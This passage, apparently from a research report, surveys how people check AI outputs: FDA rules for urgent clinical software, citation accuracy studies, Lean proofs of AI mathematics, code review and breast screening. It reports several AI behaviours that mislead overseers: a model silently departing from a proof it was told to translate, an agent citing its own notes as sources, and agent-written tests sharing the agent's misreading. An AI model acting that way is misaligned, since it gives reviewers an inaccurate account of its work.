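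The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions fails the last criterion because the clinician is unlikely to have time for an independent review. An alarm that analyses a patient's records for signs of a stroke or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) therefore counts as a medical device. Software that fails the criterion comes under FDA oversight, which can include a review before it goes on sale, but it isn't banned.

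Some of the guidance's examples differ only in how urgent the decision is. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can be exempt from enforcement. If the same program predicts the risk for the next 24 hours, it is still subject to oversight. The guidance also distinguishes software that recommends care for chronic back pain from software that recommends care after an injury, when the patient may need immediate treatment.

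The January revision changed less for urgent software than for other kinds. FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for programs that give a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met. Urgency used to count under the third criterion, on supporting the professional's decision, and now counts only under the fourth. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software is the same as before, and notes that FDA still hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

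FDA officials said at a public briefing in March, published as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that software isn't automatically a device just because it is used in acute care or produces an alert. Some predictions of harm within 24 hours may pass the fourth criterion. A large language model may pass too if it gives the professional enough information to review its recommendation independently. Each case depends on whether the professional has time to consider the basis for the recommendation.

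FDA bases its position on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. People may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the system gave no alert, and the agency argues that both become more likely under time pressure. Its only citation for this is a 2004 conference paper. The argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how many seconds or minutes a clinician needs.

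A team can measure whether its own system leaves enough time for a check. Suppose a patient needs treatment within 30 minutes of an alarm and preparing it takes ten. The clinician then has 20 minutes, which is enough if checking the records takes five. If the check takes 25 minutes, the clinician can only follow the alarm or ignore it. The real figures should come from busy shifts, when the clinician may have several patients at once. FDA doesn't recommend any particular test of whether people can review software independently, but a team could give clinicians right and wrong recommendations under the real time limit and measure how often they catch the wrong ones and how often they overturn the right ones.

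For software that clinicians do have time to check, FDA recommends describing the data and method behind it, the results of validation studies, and any missing or unexpected information about the patient. The most relevant information should come first, with further detail available on request, to avoid overloading the reader. Much of this doesn't depend on the individual patient, so staff who use an urgent alarm can study it in advance, learn which patients the alarm tends to miss, and agree on what to do when it sounds. During the emergency, they only need to see what is specific to the patient, such as the abnormal readings that set off the alarm and any missing test results.

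## Checks on summaries of material the person has not read

Outside emergencies, people often have time to check an AI system's output but not to read all the source material, such as 300 pages of medical records or 50 web pages. A summary of this material is hard to check because the person hasn't seen most of what the system used.

A person can catch an unsupported claim in a summary by looking it up in the sources, but this check won't reveal that the summary left out something important. For example, if a digest of a patient's chart links each of six medicines to the right page but omits an allergy that appears on page 212, a doctor who checks all six links will find no mistake.

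Claims that something is absent are hard to check because any page could contradict them. A single page can show that a patient has an allergy, but "the chart mentions no allergy" is true only if none of the chart's 300 pages mentions one.

### How often citations support their claims

Many AI research tools attach links to their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the links in research reports written by 14 models. It checked whether each link opened, and used an AI judge to decide whether the page was on topic and supported the claim. The table shows five of the models.

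| Model | Link opened | Page was on the right topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A reader who opens a link and sees a relevant page has therefore learned little about whether the claim is right. More searching made the problem worse. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

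These figures may overstate the problem. The judge counted uncertain cases as unsupported, and the method applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some it may not have been meant to support. Newer models may also do better. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On another benchmark, the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

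A claim with a bad citation may still be true, so a checker who rejected every badly cited claim would probably reject many correct ones. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, examined three open-source research systems and found that citations supported 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1% of the claims that needed them. In the best of the three, Nvidia's AI-Q, about 31% of the errors were claims that went beyond the system's source material. The rest were faults in the citations, such as a missing source.

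### Putting the evidence beside the claim

A reader given a link to a long document still has to find the relevant passage. In *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"* (2026), Raymond Arnold proposes that AI systems answer with an exact quotation from a primary source, with enough context to show what it means. The answer would name the quotation's author, and the reader could quickly expand the quotation into the full document.

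A simple program or a cheap model can check that the quotation is accurate, since this takes no judgement. *Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (2026) describes a similar check in SCILIRE, a tool for building scientific datasets. The tool compares each entry with the source text, shows how closely they match, and can display the three most relevant paragraphs with the matching words in bold.

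An exact quotation can mislead when it leaves out context. For example, "The drug reduced deaths" may come from a sentence that goes on to limit the finding to patients under 50. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of extracts from one system, AI-Q, and 6.4% of those from another, MS-Agent, lacked necessary context. A program that only checks whether the quoted words match the source would miss this.

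AVA, a tool for policy and development research, shows the source passage when the user hovers over a citation, and clicking opens the document with the passage highlighted. *Learning from AVA* reports that 17 of 20 interviewees gave the citations the top rating for usefulness, but they checked them selectively, typically when a claim was surprising or contained a number. None reported a mismatch between a claim and its source, but people who check this way will tend to miss errors that fit their expectations.

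In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested whether links help people catch errors. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and a simulated AI that was right half the time.

| What accompanied the AI's answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
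| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Links without an explanation raised the share of errors people caught from about 22% to 32%, and people also overturned fewer correct answers. Adding an explanation undid most of the improvement in catching errors. People caught few errors in any condition, partly because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

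Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link reached the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. People who open links may be more careful anyway, but the result still supports Arnold's preference for evidence people can see without clicking.

Making evidence easier to find can save time without helping people catch more errors. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) had 60 people look for errors in summaries of basketball games. When they could hover over a number to see its source in the data, they decided 20% faster on average but were no better at finding errors. *HoT* (2025) also found that highlighting the facts behind an answer speeds up checking, but it cites earlier work in which poor highlights made people less accurate.

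In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30% of the answers were wrong. Each person saw one of three kinds of evidence: the full article, three passages chosen by a search program, or an AI's explanation. The last two columns of the table are estimates calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

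| Evidence | Time per check | Overall accuracy | Catch rate | Wrongful overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 40% | 2% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people who saw the AI's explanation missed more than half of the errors. The instructions told them that a different AI would check the answer, but the researchers had asked that AI to justify it. A more neutral explanation might do less harm. The passages cut checking time by over a quarter without lowering the share of errors people caught, though people probably rejected more right answers.

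### When an answer combines several sources

A commenter on Arnold's proposal objected that it works only when someone has already stated the fact explicitly and at a suitable level. If a person wants an explanation or a synthesis, there may be no sentence to quote. Arnold agreed that most of what people want from language models is explanation or synthesis. He suggested that the system should write the synthesis, check each claim against the original sources, keep those sources visible and label its inferences.

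The experiment by Irons and colleagues supports the objection. People judged lists and summaries less accurately than simple facts such as a study's location. They judged these longer answers more accurately with the full article than with the AI's explanation. They also seemed to do better with the article than with the three passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

AI systems also make more mistakes when they combine documents. Hirsch and colleagues found faults in 0.9% of the sentences they sampled from MS-Agent's summaries of single documents, but in 46.6% of the sentences from its notes on several documents. The same comparison in AI-Q is less clear, because a weaker model writes its notes. Giving AI-Q's report writer the original extracts instead of the notes raised the share of supported claims from 64.5% to 69.7%. An instruction to avoid uncited information worked equally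 well. Both gains are slightly larger than the standard error of each figure.

Labelling inferences shows readers how to check each part of a synthesis. Suppose a town had 12,000 households in 2015 according to one source, and 15,000 in 2025 according to another. A system could write that the number grew by 25%, label this as a calculation and quote both sources, so a reader could confirm it in seconds. If the system added that a new railway caused the growth, that claim would need a different label, because neither source mentions a cause.

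*From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations* (2026) argues for describing how a source supports a claim, not just whether it does. It also discusses InkSync, an editing tool that highlights information a model appears to have added and prompts the user to verify it.

A label can't establish that an inference is right. *Position: Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that retrieving documents lets people verify what the sources contain but not how the AI reasons about them. Both household figures could be correct and the railway still irrelevant. To judge whether the railway mattered, the checker needs some knowledge of the town or evidence from elsewhere. For important claims, Arnold would have a stronger model look for evidence on both sides. This is similar to the outside fact-checking that helped AI raters in the tests by Zhu and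 colleagues.

### Data analyses, medical charts and agents' reports

Hamel Husain, who advises companies on evaluating AI products, applies similar ideas to other kinds of work in *"It's Hard to Eval" Is a Product Smell* (2026). He sketches new designs for three products that gave users a finished result and little way to check it. The sketches are examples of good practice, and he gives no measurements of whether they help people catch errors.

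Husain's design is for a product that answers business questions, such as how much net revenue a company earned last quarter. The reply names any earlier analysis it relied on and that analysis's author. It also defines net revenue, which may or may not include returns. An accompanying notebook contains the database queries, a breakdown of the total and a list of what the system could not verify. A total of £3 million may look plausible, but a breakdown showing £1.5 million each for January and February and nothing for March suggests that the March data are missing.

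Another product writes lesson plans for physical education teachers. Husain suggests that it start from a plan that schools already use and show the teacher each change with a reason. Checking a few changes takes less work than judging a whole plan, but the teacher also has to consider whether the unchanged parts still fit. A game designed for 20 pupils may be unsafe with 35, even if every edit is sensible.

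In Husain's medical example, an AI system reads an injured worker's chart and writes an expert opinion, often of 50 pages or more. Checking the opinion can take the doctor as long as writing one. In his redesign, the system extracts facts from the chart, links each one to its page, and points out where two examinations conflict or the chart leaves a question open. The doctor settles these points, and the system then assembles the report from what the doctor has checked. The doctor does the hardest part of the synthesis, although the system still chooses which facts to extract.

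Visible contradictions in an explanation may help people catch errors. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people accepted wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent and 69.7% when it contradicted itself. One explanation put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but the population figures it gave work out to about half. Only three of the 12 wrong answers had contradictory explanations, and none of the right ones did, so the experiment can't show whether contradictions also make people reject right answers.

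In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, showing people that two AI assessments conflicted didn't change their behaviour. A conflict between two medical examinations may be more useful, because the doctor can open both records and look for the reason.

AVA decides whether to decline a question by having a separate model measure how many of the draft's claims the documents directly support and how far the sources agree. With about 50 reports in its library, AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports, it declined fewer than 10% with the same threshold for answering. Many of the early refusals were therefore due to gaps in the library. A refusal should name the collection the system searched, so that users don't conclude that no evidence exists.

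Most interviewees welcomed AVA's refusals, but one said that repeated refusals would make them use Google instead. People with access to AVA did not report saving more time than people randomly assigned to a waiting list. This result is weak evidence about the value of citations, because 80% of the people without AVA were using another AI service and many participants never completed the final survey.

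Like the FDA, Husain recommends showing the most important information first. He would put sources, assumptions and known problems in the reply and show the full analysis on request. He would also hide some details as users come to trust the system. It would be safer to hide details only where tests show that the system is reliable, and to show them again after each update. Anything that could change the decision should stay in view, since many people never open hidden details.

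An AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps, often ends with a report on its work. If it reports that it tested a web form, the user needs evidence beyond the report. Husain notes that the coding agents Cursor and Devin record short videos of the changes they make to an interface. A video can show that the form worked once, but not what happens when someone enters an invalid address. The software that runs the agent can also log every file the agent changed and every test it ran, including failures. The user can then check the log for actions the report leaves out, as well as reviewing the code changes.

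Citations in an agent's report should lead to sources the agent didn't write. Hirsch and colleagues found that MS-Agent's final reports sometimes cited the system's own notes instead of the source documents.

### Choosing which claims to check

Suppose a research report contains 40 claims, and finding and reading the evidence for each takes two minutes. Checking them all would take 80 minutes. If a quotation beside each claim cut the time per claim to 15 seconds, the whole check would take 10 minutes. This saving is hypothetical and much larger than those in the experiments, where linked references and retrieved passages saved between 20% and 28% of the time. Real reports can also be longer. *DeepResearch Bench* (2025) found that one system's reports contained an average of 111 citations that supported their claims. At two minutes each, checking these would take nearly four hours.

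A reader without 80 minutes could check a random sample. Suppose 4 of the 40 claims are wrong and the reader recognises every wrong claim they check. If they check 10, the chance that they miss all four errors because all four are among the 30 unchecked claims is 30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37, or about 30%.

| Claims checked at random | Time at two minutes each | Chance of missing all four errors |
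|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 minutes | 57% |
| 10 | 20 minutes | 30% |
| 20 | 40 minutes | 5% |
| 40 | 80 minutes | 0% |

With quotations that take 15 seconds to check, the reader could check all 40 claims in the time it would otherwise take to check five. At a catch rate of 74%, the estimate for people with the full article in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, they would catch about three of the four errors.

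Random sampling treats every claim as equally important. Suppose six of the 40 claims would change the reader's decision if they were false, and one of the six is false. In 30 minutes, the reader can check 15 claims at two minutes each. A random sample of 15 would include the false one only 37.5% of the time. Checking all six first is better, and it leaves 18 minutes to check nine of the other 34.

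The reader should choose those nine at random, because people who check only what looks suspicious will miss errors that look plausible. If one of the nine is wrong, the 25 unchecked claims probably contain about three more errors, and the reader should either check those claims too or send the report back. A team that knows where its system tends to fail can sample those kinds of claims more heavily. For example, the weakest system that Hirsch and colleagues tested often attached an invented, precise statistic to a real source that didn't contain it.

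### Looking for omissions

Even a reader who checks all 40 claims won't discover what the report left out. Some measures of citation quality count missing citations. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing research tools, gives an example in which four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its citation accuracy is 4/7. The sources could have provided ten accurate citations for the answer's statements, so its citation thoroughness is 4/10. But citation thoroughness still covers only the statements in the answer, so it can't reveal a fact the answer never mentions.

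Measuring omissions requires a separate list of what the answer should have used. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) compared the sources a small research model cited with a list of the relevant evidence, and found that the model cited only about 40% of it. Most of it would have been missing even if every citation had supported its claim.

A checker can also estimate how much a summary leaves out by starting from the sources. They can pick 20 pages of a chart at random and note the important facts before reading the digest. If the pages contain ten such facts and the digest includes eight, it may be missing about a fifth of the important facts in the chart, though ten facts give only a rough estimate. For a research report, a librarian could run an independent search. If the librarian finds 20 relevant studies and the report cites eight of them, the report probably covers about 40% of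 the relevant studies. The true share will be lower if both searches tend to miss the same obscure studies.

Designers can make some omissions visible with a checklist. A chart digest could have fixed entries for allergies, current medicines, earlier operations and conflicting diagnoses. The system would fill each one with a fact and its page number, or with "not found" and a list of any pages it couldn't read. A doctor who sees "not found" under allergies can then search the chart for them. A checklist covers only what its designers thought of, so it doesn't replace reading a sample of the chart.

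Arranging evidence spatially may also help people check a summary. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes a tool that does this so that users can inspect what a summary covers and where its claims come from. People checked summaries faster and more accurately with it than with a linear layout. However, the reported gains are for checking relevance and consistency with the sources, and the paper illustrates checking coverage only with example scenarios.

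A team can adapt the method of planted errors to omissions by removing an important fact from some summaries and leaving others complete. If few doctors notice when a summary omits an allergy, the system should show the chart's allergy record beside every summary.

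## Checks on proofs and code, which need deep understanding

Unlike a summary, which has to be checked against evidence found elsewhere, a proof or a program contains most of what a checker needs, but following it can take weeks. In 2013 Harald Helfgott, a researcher at France's National Center for Scientific Research, claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that his first version had problems and that the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. Other mathematicians had to work through those pages or take the result on trust until November 2026, when a formal version of the proof passed a computer check.

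### What a formal proof leaves for people to check

A formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can confirm each one. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel applies the same check whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and however long it is. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem with about 13 million lines of code.

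A formal proof is a certificate only for its formal statement, so people still need to check what the proof assumes and whether the statement matches the intended claim. The first check is quick. Lean lets authors write "sorry" in place of a missing step and add their own axioms, but it can also automatically list everything a proof assumes. For example, the notes to one proof on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, list three standard axioms and no "sorry". According to the same notes, the theorem is weaker than a related benchmark problem requires, which the list of axioms could not have shown.

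The second check takes judgement, because a person has to decide whether the formal statement means what it should. But it can still save a lot of reading. In August 2026, OpenAI published ten mathematical results in a 249-page manuscript. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, checking the translation into Lean requires reading only twelve statements and any unfamiliar definitions they use.

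Five physicists made this kind of check on a much longer proof. In October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the first part of the Yang–Mills problem, which asks whether a theory central to particle physics is mathematically sound. The physicists confirmed that the formal statement matched the problem, and about two weeks after the announcement they said they were satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof.

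### Proving the wrong statement

Suppose a bank wants proof that its software never lets a withdrawal push an account below zero. Someone writes the formal statement "for all natural numbers *b* and *w*, *b* − *w* ≥ 0", where *b* is the balance and *w* is the withdrawal. Lean accepts a proof of this, but natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0. The theorem is true for Lean's subtraction but useless to the bank, because a customer with £2 who withdraws £3 would end up at −£1.

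If the author uses integers instead, 2 − 3 equals −1 and the statement is false, so Lean can't prove it. The author then has to add the missing condition, that *w* is no larger than *b*, and show that the software enforces it.

Other definitions in Lean supply a default value where ordinary mathematics has none. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) defines a number as the smallest *n* for which *x* + *y* = *n* has no solution in natural numbers. No such *n* exists, because *x* = *n* and *y* = 0 is always a solution. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set returns 0 when the set is empty, so someone who formalizes this definition can prove facts about a number that doesn't exist.

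This kind of mismatch has affected research problems too. In November 2025, Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, produced a Lean proof for problem 124 in a catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Aristotle proved the version without that condition, which is easier because it follows from a known result. In Nguyễn's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), a thread on the Lean community's forum, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied within an hour that someone who knew the problem had to confirm the statement first.

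A checker who compared the formal version with either of the two incomplete papers might have found nothing wrong. The failure with problem 480 in the same catalogue was simpler. According to the mathematician John Baez, an error in the formal statement let Aristotle find a trivial proof. A careful comparison with the original wording could reveal that kind of error, but a checker of problem 124 had to know what Erdős had meant.

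Checkers can also test a formal statement on cases they already understand. Putting a balance of 2 and a withdrawal of 3 into the bank's theorem exposes the fault in seconds. A suspiciously short proof of a problem that experts have failed to solve for decades is another reason to reread the statement. The people who run Lean's public leaderboard review each new problem statement before accepting it and use software to check the submitted proofs.

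### When the formal proof differs from the written one

Even if the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* is 0, although the original expression equals 1. The model's instructions were to translate this argument into Lean, but it used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted the result. The theorem was true, but a reader who assumed that Lean had checked the written proof would have accepted a false factorisation.

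A similar mismatch appeared in a much larger proof. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with its accompanying Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order *m* using derivatives of the input up to order *m* + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives up to order *m* + 5, so it is weaker. A bound on pressure also differs between the paper and the code, both in its content and in the argument behind it.

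The main theorem is not in dispute. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. But a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma can't rely on the Lean check, which covers only a weaker one. They need to check the written argument or work from the Lean version.

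Asking another AI system to compare the two versions may not be enough. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI systems doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta's paper reported formalising 56% of the target statements in one book. A member of the Lean community who examined that book couldn't find a single formalised statement without a fatal error.

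Later projects have done better. Quanta Magazine reports that experts accepted Anthropic's Fermat proof and several large formalisations by the start-up Axiom Math. Axiom says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers while formalising the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages. Formalisation can therefore expose mistakes in written mathematics if someone records where the formal argument had to depart from the text.

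Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can decide, for every possible text, whether a definition like the one with the missing smallest number makes sense. This rules out a perfect automatic translator. People can still check a particular statement, which is all most users need.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The average result took as much computing as about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of results with a complete Lean proof at 42%, while Quanta Magazine puts it at about a third.

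| | With a Lean proof | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| To accept the main result, a checker has to read | The formal statement, its definitions and the list of axioms | The whole argument, and any unproved results it relies on |
| An error in a step of the proof | Makes Lean reject the proof | Stays until a reader finds it |
| Still open after that check | Whether the written proof is right, and whether the result is new or important | Whether the result is new or important |

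Checking a formal statement takes much less work than checking a complete argument. If 42% of the 372 main results have Lean proofs, a specialist would have to check about 156 formal statements and 216 complete arguments. If each statement takes half a day and each argument takes a week, the statements would take 78 days and the arguments more than four years.

The first errors appeared within a day. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. According to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs or correct claims. Fakti reports that OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) says outside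 experts found the error behind the withdrawals.

These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but that is not an error rate, because specialists had hardly begun to read the rest. The way OpenAI selected the results could also have raised the share that are wrong. The model attempted about 4,000 problems. If it had produced a wrong but convincing proof for 1% of them, and OpenAI had released all of these, 40 of the 372 main results would be wrong. Lean would have rejected any such proof that someone tried to formalise faithfully. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems that the model failed to solve.

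Verdicts from mathematicians have come slowly. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, so the 42% may be spread unevenly across fields. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the majority without Lean proofs. His view is an informed guess, and mathematicians would need years to read the proofs and count how many hold up.

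Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thinks OpenAI should have announced the formally verified manuscripts first, which would have let specialists start with the results that were quickest to check. OpenAI changed its approach later in October, when it claimed to have disproved a long-standing hypothesis about how fast algorithms can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three specialists, two of whom had helped formulate the hypothesis, agreed to examine the proof, and that OpenAI published both the text and a Lean version at their request.

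### What a reviewer can confirm about code

Few software projects have a formal proof, so reviewers rely on less complete evidence. Wang, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), in *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research*, define verification as a user's ability to judge whether a coding agent's outputs are correct for the task. They measure how verifiable the outputs are with this formula:

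Verifiability = E[*A*(*s*, *y*)]

Here *s* is the person's verdict on an output, *y* is the correct verdict, *A* is a measure of agreement such as accuracy, and E is the average over outputs and tasks. Verifiability therefore depends on the person as well as the agent. The same program may score high with an experienced developer and low with a beginner.

If *A* is plain accuracy, a user who accepts everything from a reliable agent gets a high score. A better choice is the average of the catch rate and the share of correct outputs accepted. Someone who accepts everything then scores 0.5, while the checker who caught 60% of errors and overturned 10% of correct outputs scores 0.75. The formula also leaves out the time each review takes.

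The usual kinds of evidence each confirm something different. Suppose a shop asks an agent to make delivery free for orders of £50 or more, but the agent makes it free only for orders above £50. A customer who spends exactly £50 will wrongly be charged for delivery.

| Evidence | What the reviewer can confirm | What happens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Types, which label each value as a number, text and so on | The program doesn't use one kind of value where it needs another | The check passes, because the total is a number either way |
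| Tests | The program gives the expected results for the inputs tested | They catch the error only if one uses exactly £50 and expects free delivery |
| Diff, a list of the lines added and removed | Exactly what changed in the code | The reviewer sees "> 50" and has to notice that it should be "≥ 50" |
| Preview | How the page looks in the state shown | A basket of £60 correctly shows free delivery |
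| Recorded run | What the program did on that occasion | The same basket goes through checkout without a problem |

The diff is the only evidence certain to contain the error, but it is also the hardest to read. Wang and colleagues found that agents' changes are consistently longer than the reference solutions in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. A reviewer who would notice one wrong symbol in ten lines may miss it in 400 lines.

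Tests may not solve this problem, because agents often write them together with the code. An agent that has misread "£50 or more" as "more than £50" will probably write a test for a delivery charge on a £50 order. The test will then pass even though the code is wrong. Wang and colleagues argue that such tests are no longer independent evidence, because the user has to check whether they match the intention. This check is the same as reading a formal statement, except that tests cover only a few inputs.

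An agent's tests are still worth running because they catch coding mistakes. Suppose 10 of 100 changes are wrong, six because of coding mistakes and four because the agent misunderstood the request. If its tests catch five of the coding mistakes and none of the misunderstandings, four of the five remaining errors are misunderstandings, so the reviewer should spend most of the time comparing the tests with the request.

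Tests become stronger evidence when the person who made the request writes down the expected results for a few cases, including boundary cases, before the agent starts. A team can also measure how good its tests are by planting errors in the code. If someone changes "≥" to ">" and every test still passes, the tests don't cover the boundary.

For people who can't read code, Wang and colleagues suggest adapting the evidence to the task. An agent that builds a web page would show the page, and one that processes data would summarise the main steps, such as how it handled missing values. A statement such as "removed 1,200 rows with no date" lets the user judge that decision. The software should count those rows itself, since the agent's own account may be wrong.

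### What merge and revert rates show

Companies record how many changes reviewers accept (merge) and how many the team later undoes (reverts). Review can work less well after developers start using AI agents even if neither rate changes, as the hypothetical figures below show.

| For every 100 changes | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong changes submitted | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong changes rejected | 16 | 8 |
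| Right changes rejected | 4 | 12 |
| Changes merged | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong changes merged | 4 | 12 |
| Merged changes later reverted | 2 | 2 |

The merge and revert rates are identical, but the catch rate has fallen from 80% to 40% and three times as many errors get through. Reverts don't necessarily rise with errors, because some faults take months to appear and developers often repair a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. They may also fail to trace a fault to its source in code that nobody on the team wrote.

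Flat revert rates make it unlikely that agents have caused a wave of obvious failures, because teams would usually undo those quickly. But if agents double the number of changes, a flat rate still means twice as many reverts. To find out how well people review, the team would need to plant known errors among the changes, or have a second reviewer examine a random sample of merged changes in depth.

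### What no certificate covers

A correct result may be old or unimportant. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing solutions, and that "open" meant only that the catalogue's owner didn't know of a solution. Lean proofs of all ten would not have shown that the solutions already existed. Lean proofs also didn't settle who deserved credit for the ten results of August 2026. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

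Code that passes every test may still be badly designed. Suppose an agent corrects the delivery rule but copies it into four files. Each copy works, so no test of today's behaviour will fail, but when the shop raises the threshold to £60, a developer has to find all four. A reviewer has to know how the shop is likely to change, and the agent may have no information about that.

Someone also has to decide what the software should do or which theorem to prove. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) models human effort on a task as the work of specifying, checking, correcting and dividing it up. Automatic checks can make the effort of checking almost independent of the task's size, but people still have to specify every decision that the agent can't infer. If a program involves 1,000 decisions and 10% depend on the customer's wishes, someone has to settle about 100 of them. The model's assumptions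 make this number grow in proportion to the task's size, but one general instruction can sometimes settle many decisions at once.

Finally, a certificate can establish that a result is right without helping anyone understand it. Bastounis and colleagues quote a declaration, initiated by 25 Fields medalists, that describes solving problems as a means to conceptual understanding. A physicist may be content to know that Yang–Mills theory is sound, but a mathematician who wants to extend the proof has to understand how it works.

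Software teams have a more practical need to understand their code, because someone has to repair it when it fails. Wang and colleagues cite a survey in which less experienced developers reported both the largest productivity gains from AI and the most difficulty reviewing its code. Before merging an important change, a team can test the reviewer's understanding by asking them to predict what the program will do with an unfamiliar input and to say where they would look if it did something else.

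## Checks where a mistake is costly, in cancer screening and face recognition

A missed tumour or a wrongful arrest can do permanent harm. In both cancer screening and face recognition, an AI system picks out a few cases from a very large number, and people have to check its choices. Researchers have tested this arrangement for breast screening in a randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Police using face recognition have relied on comparing two photographs, which looks much easier than reading a breast scan, and have arrested innocent people.

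### How double reading works and where AI fits

European breast screening programmes, like the one in Aberdeen, normally have two people read every mammogram, because one reader misses cancers that another would find. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* examined Norway's programme, where two radiologists read each mammogram independently. For 23% of the cancers found at screening, one of the two had scored the mammogram as negative.

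When two readers disagree about whether to recall a woman for more tests, the case goes to arbitration in Britain and to a consensus meeting in Sweden and Norway. Both resemble the tie-breaker arrangement, except that the people deciding can usually see the earlier verdicts. Their decisions can also be wrong. In Norway, women cleared at a consensus meeting were more likely to have cancer later than women cleared by both readers.

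Double reading takes twice the staff time, mostly spent on mammograms that show no cancer, and Britain has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs. AI could save some of this time or find more cancers, depending on where in the reading process a service uses it. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* describes the first three options in the table. Aberdeen used the fourth with Mia.

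| Role of the AI | What happens | Main risk |
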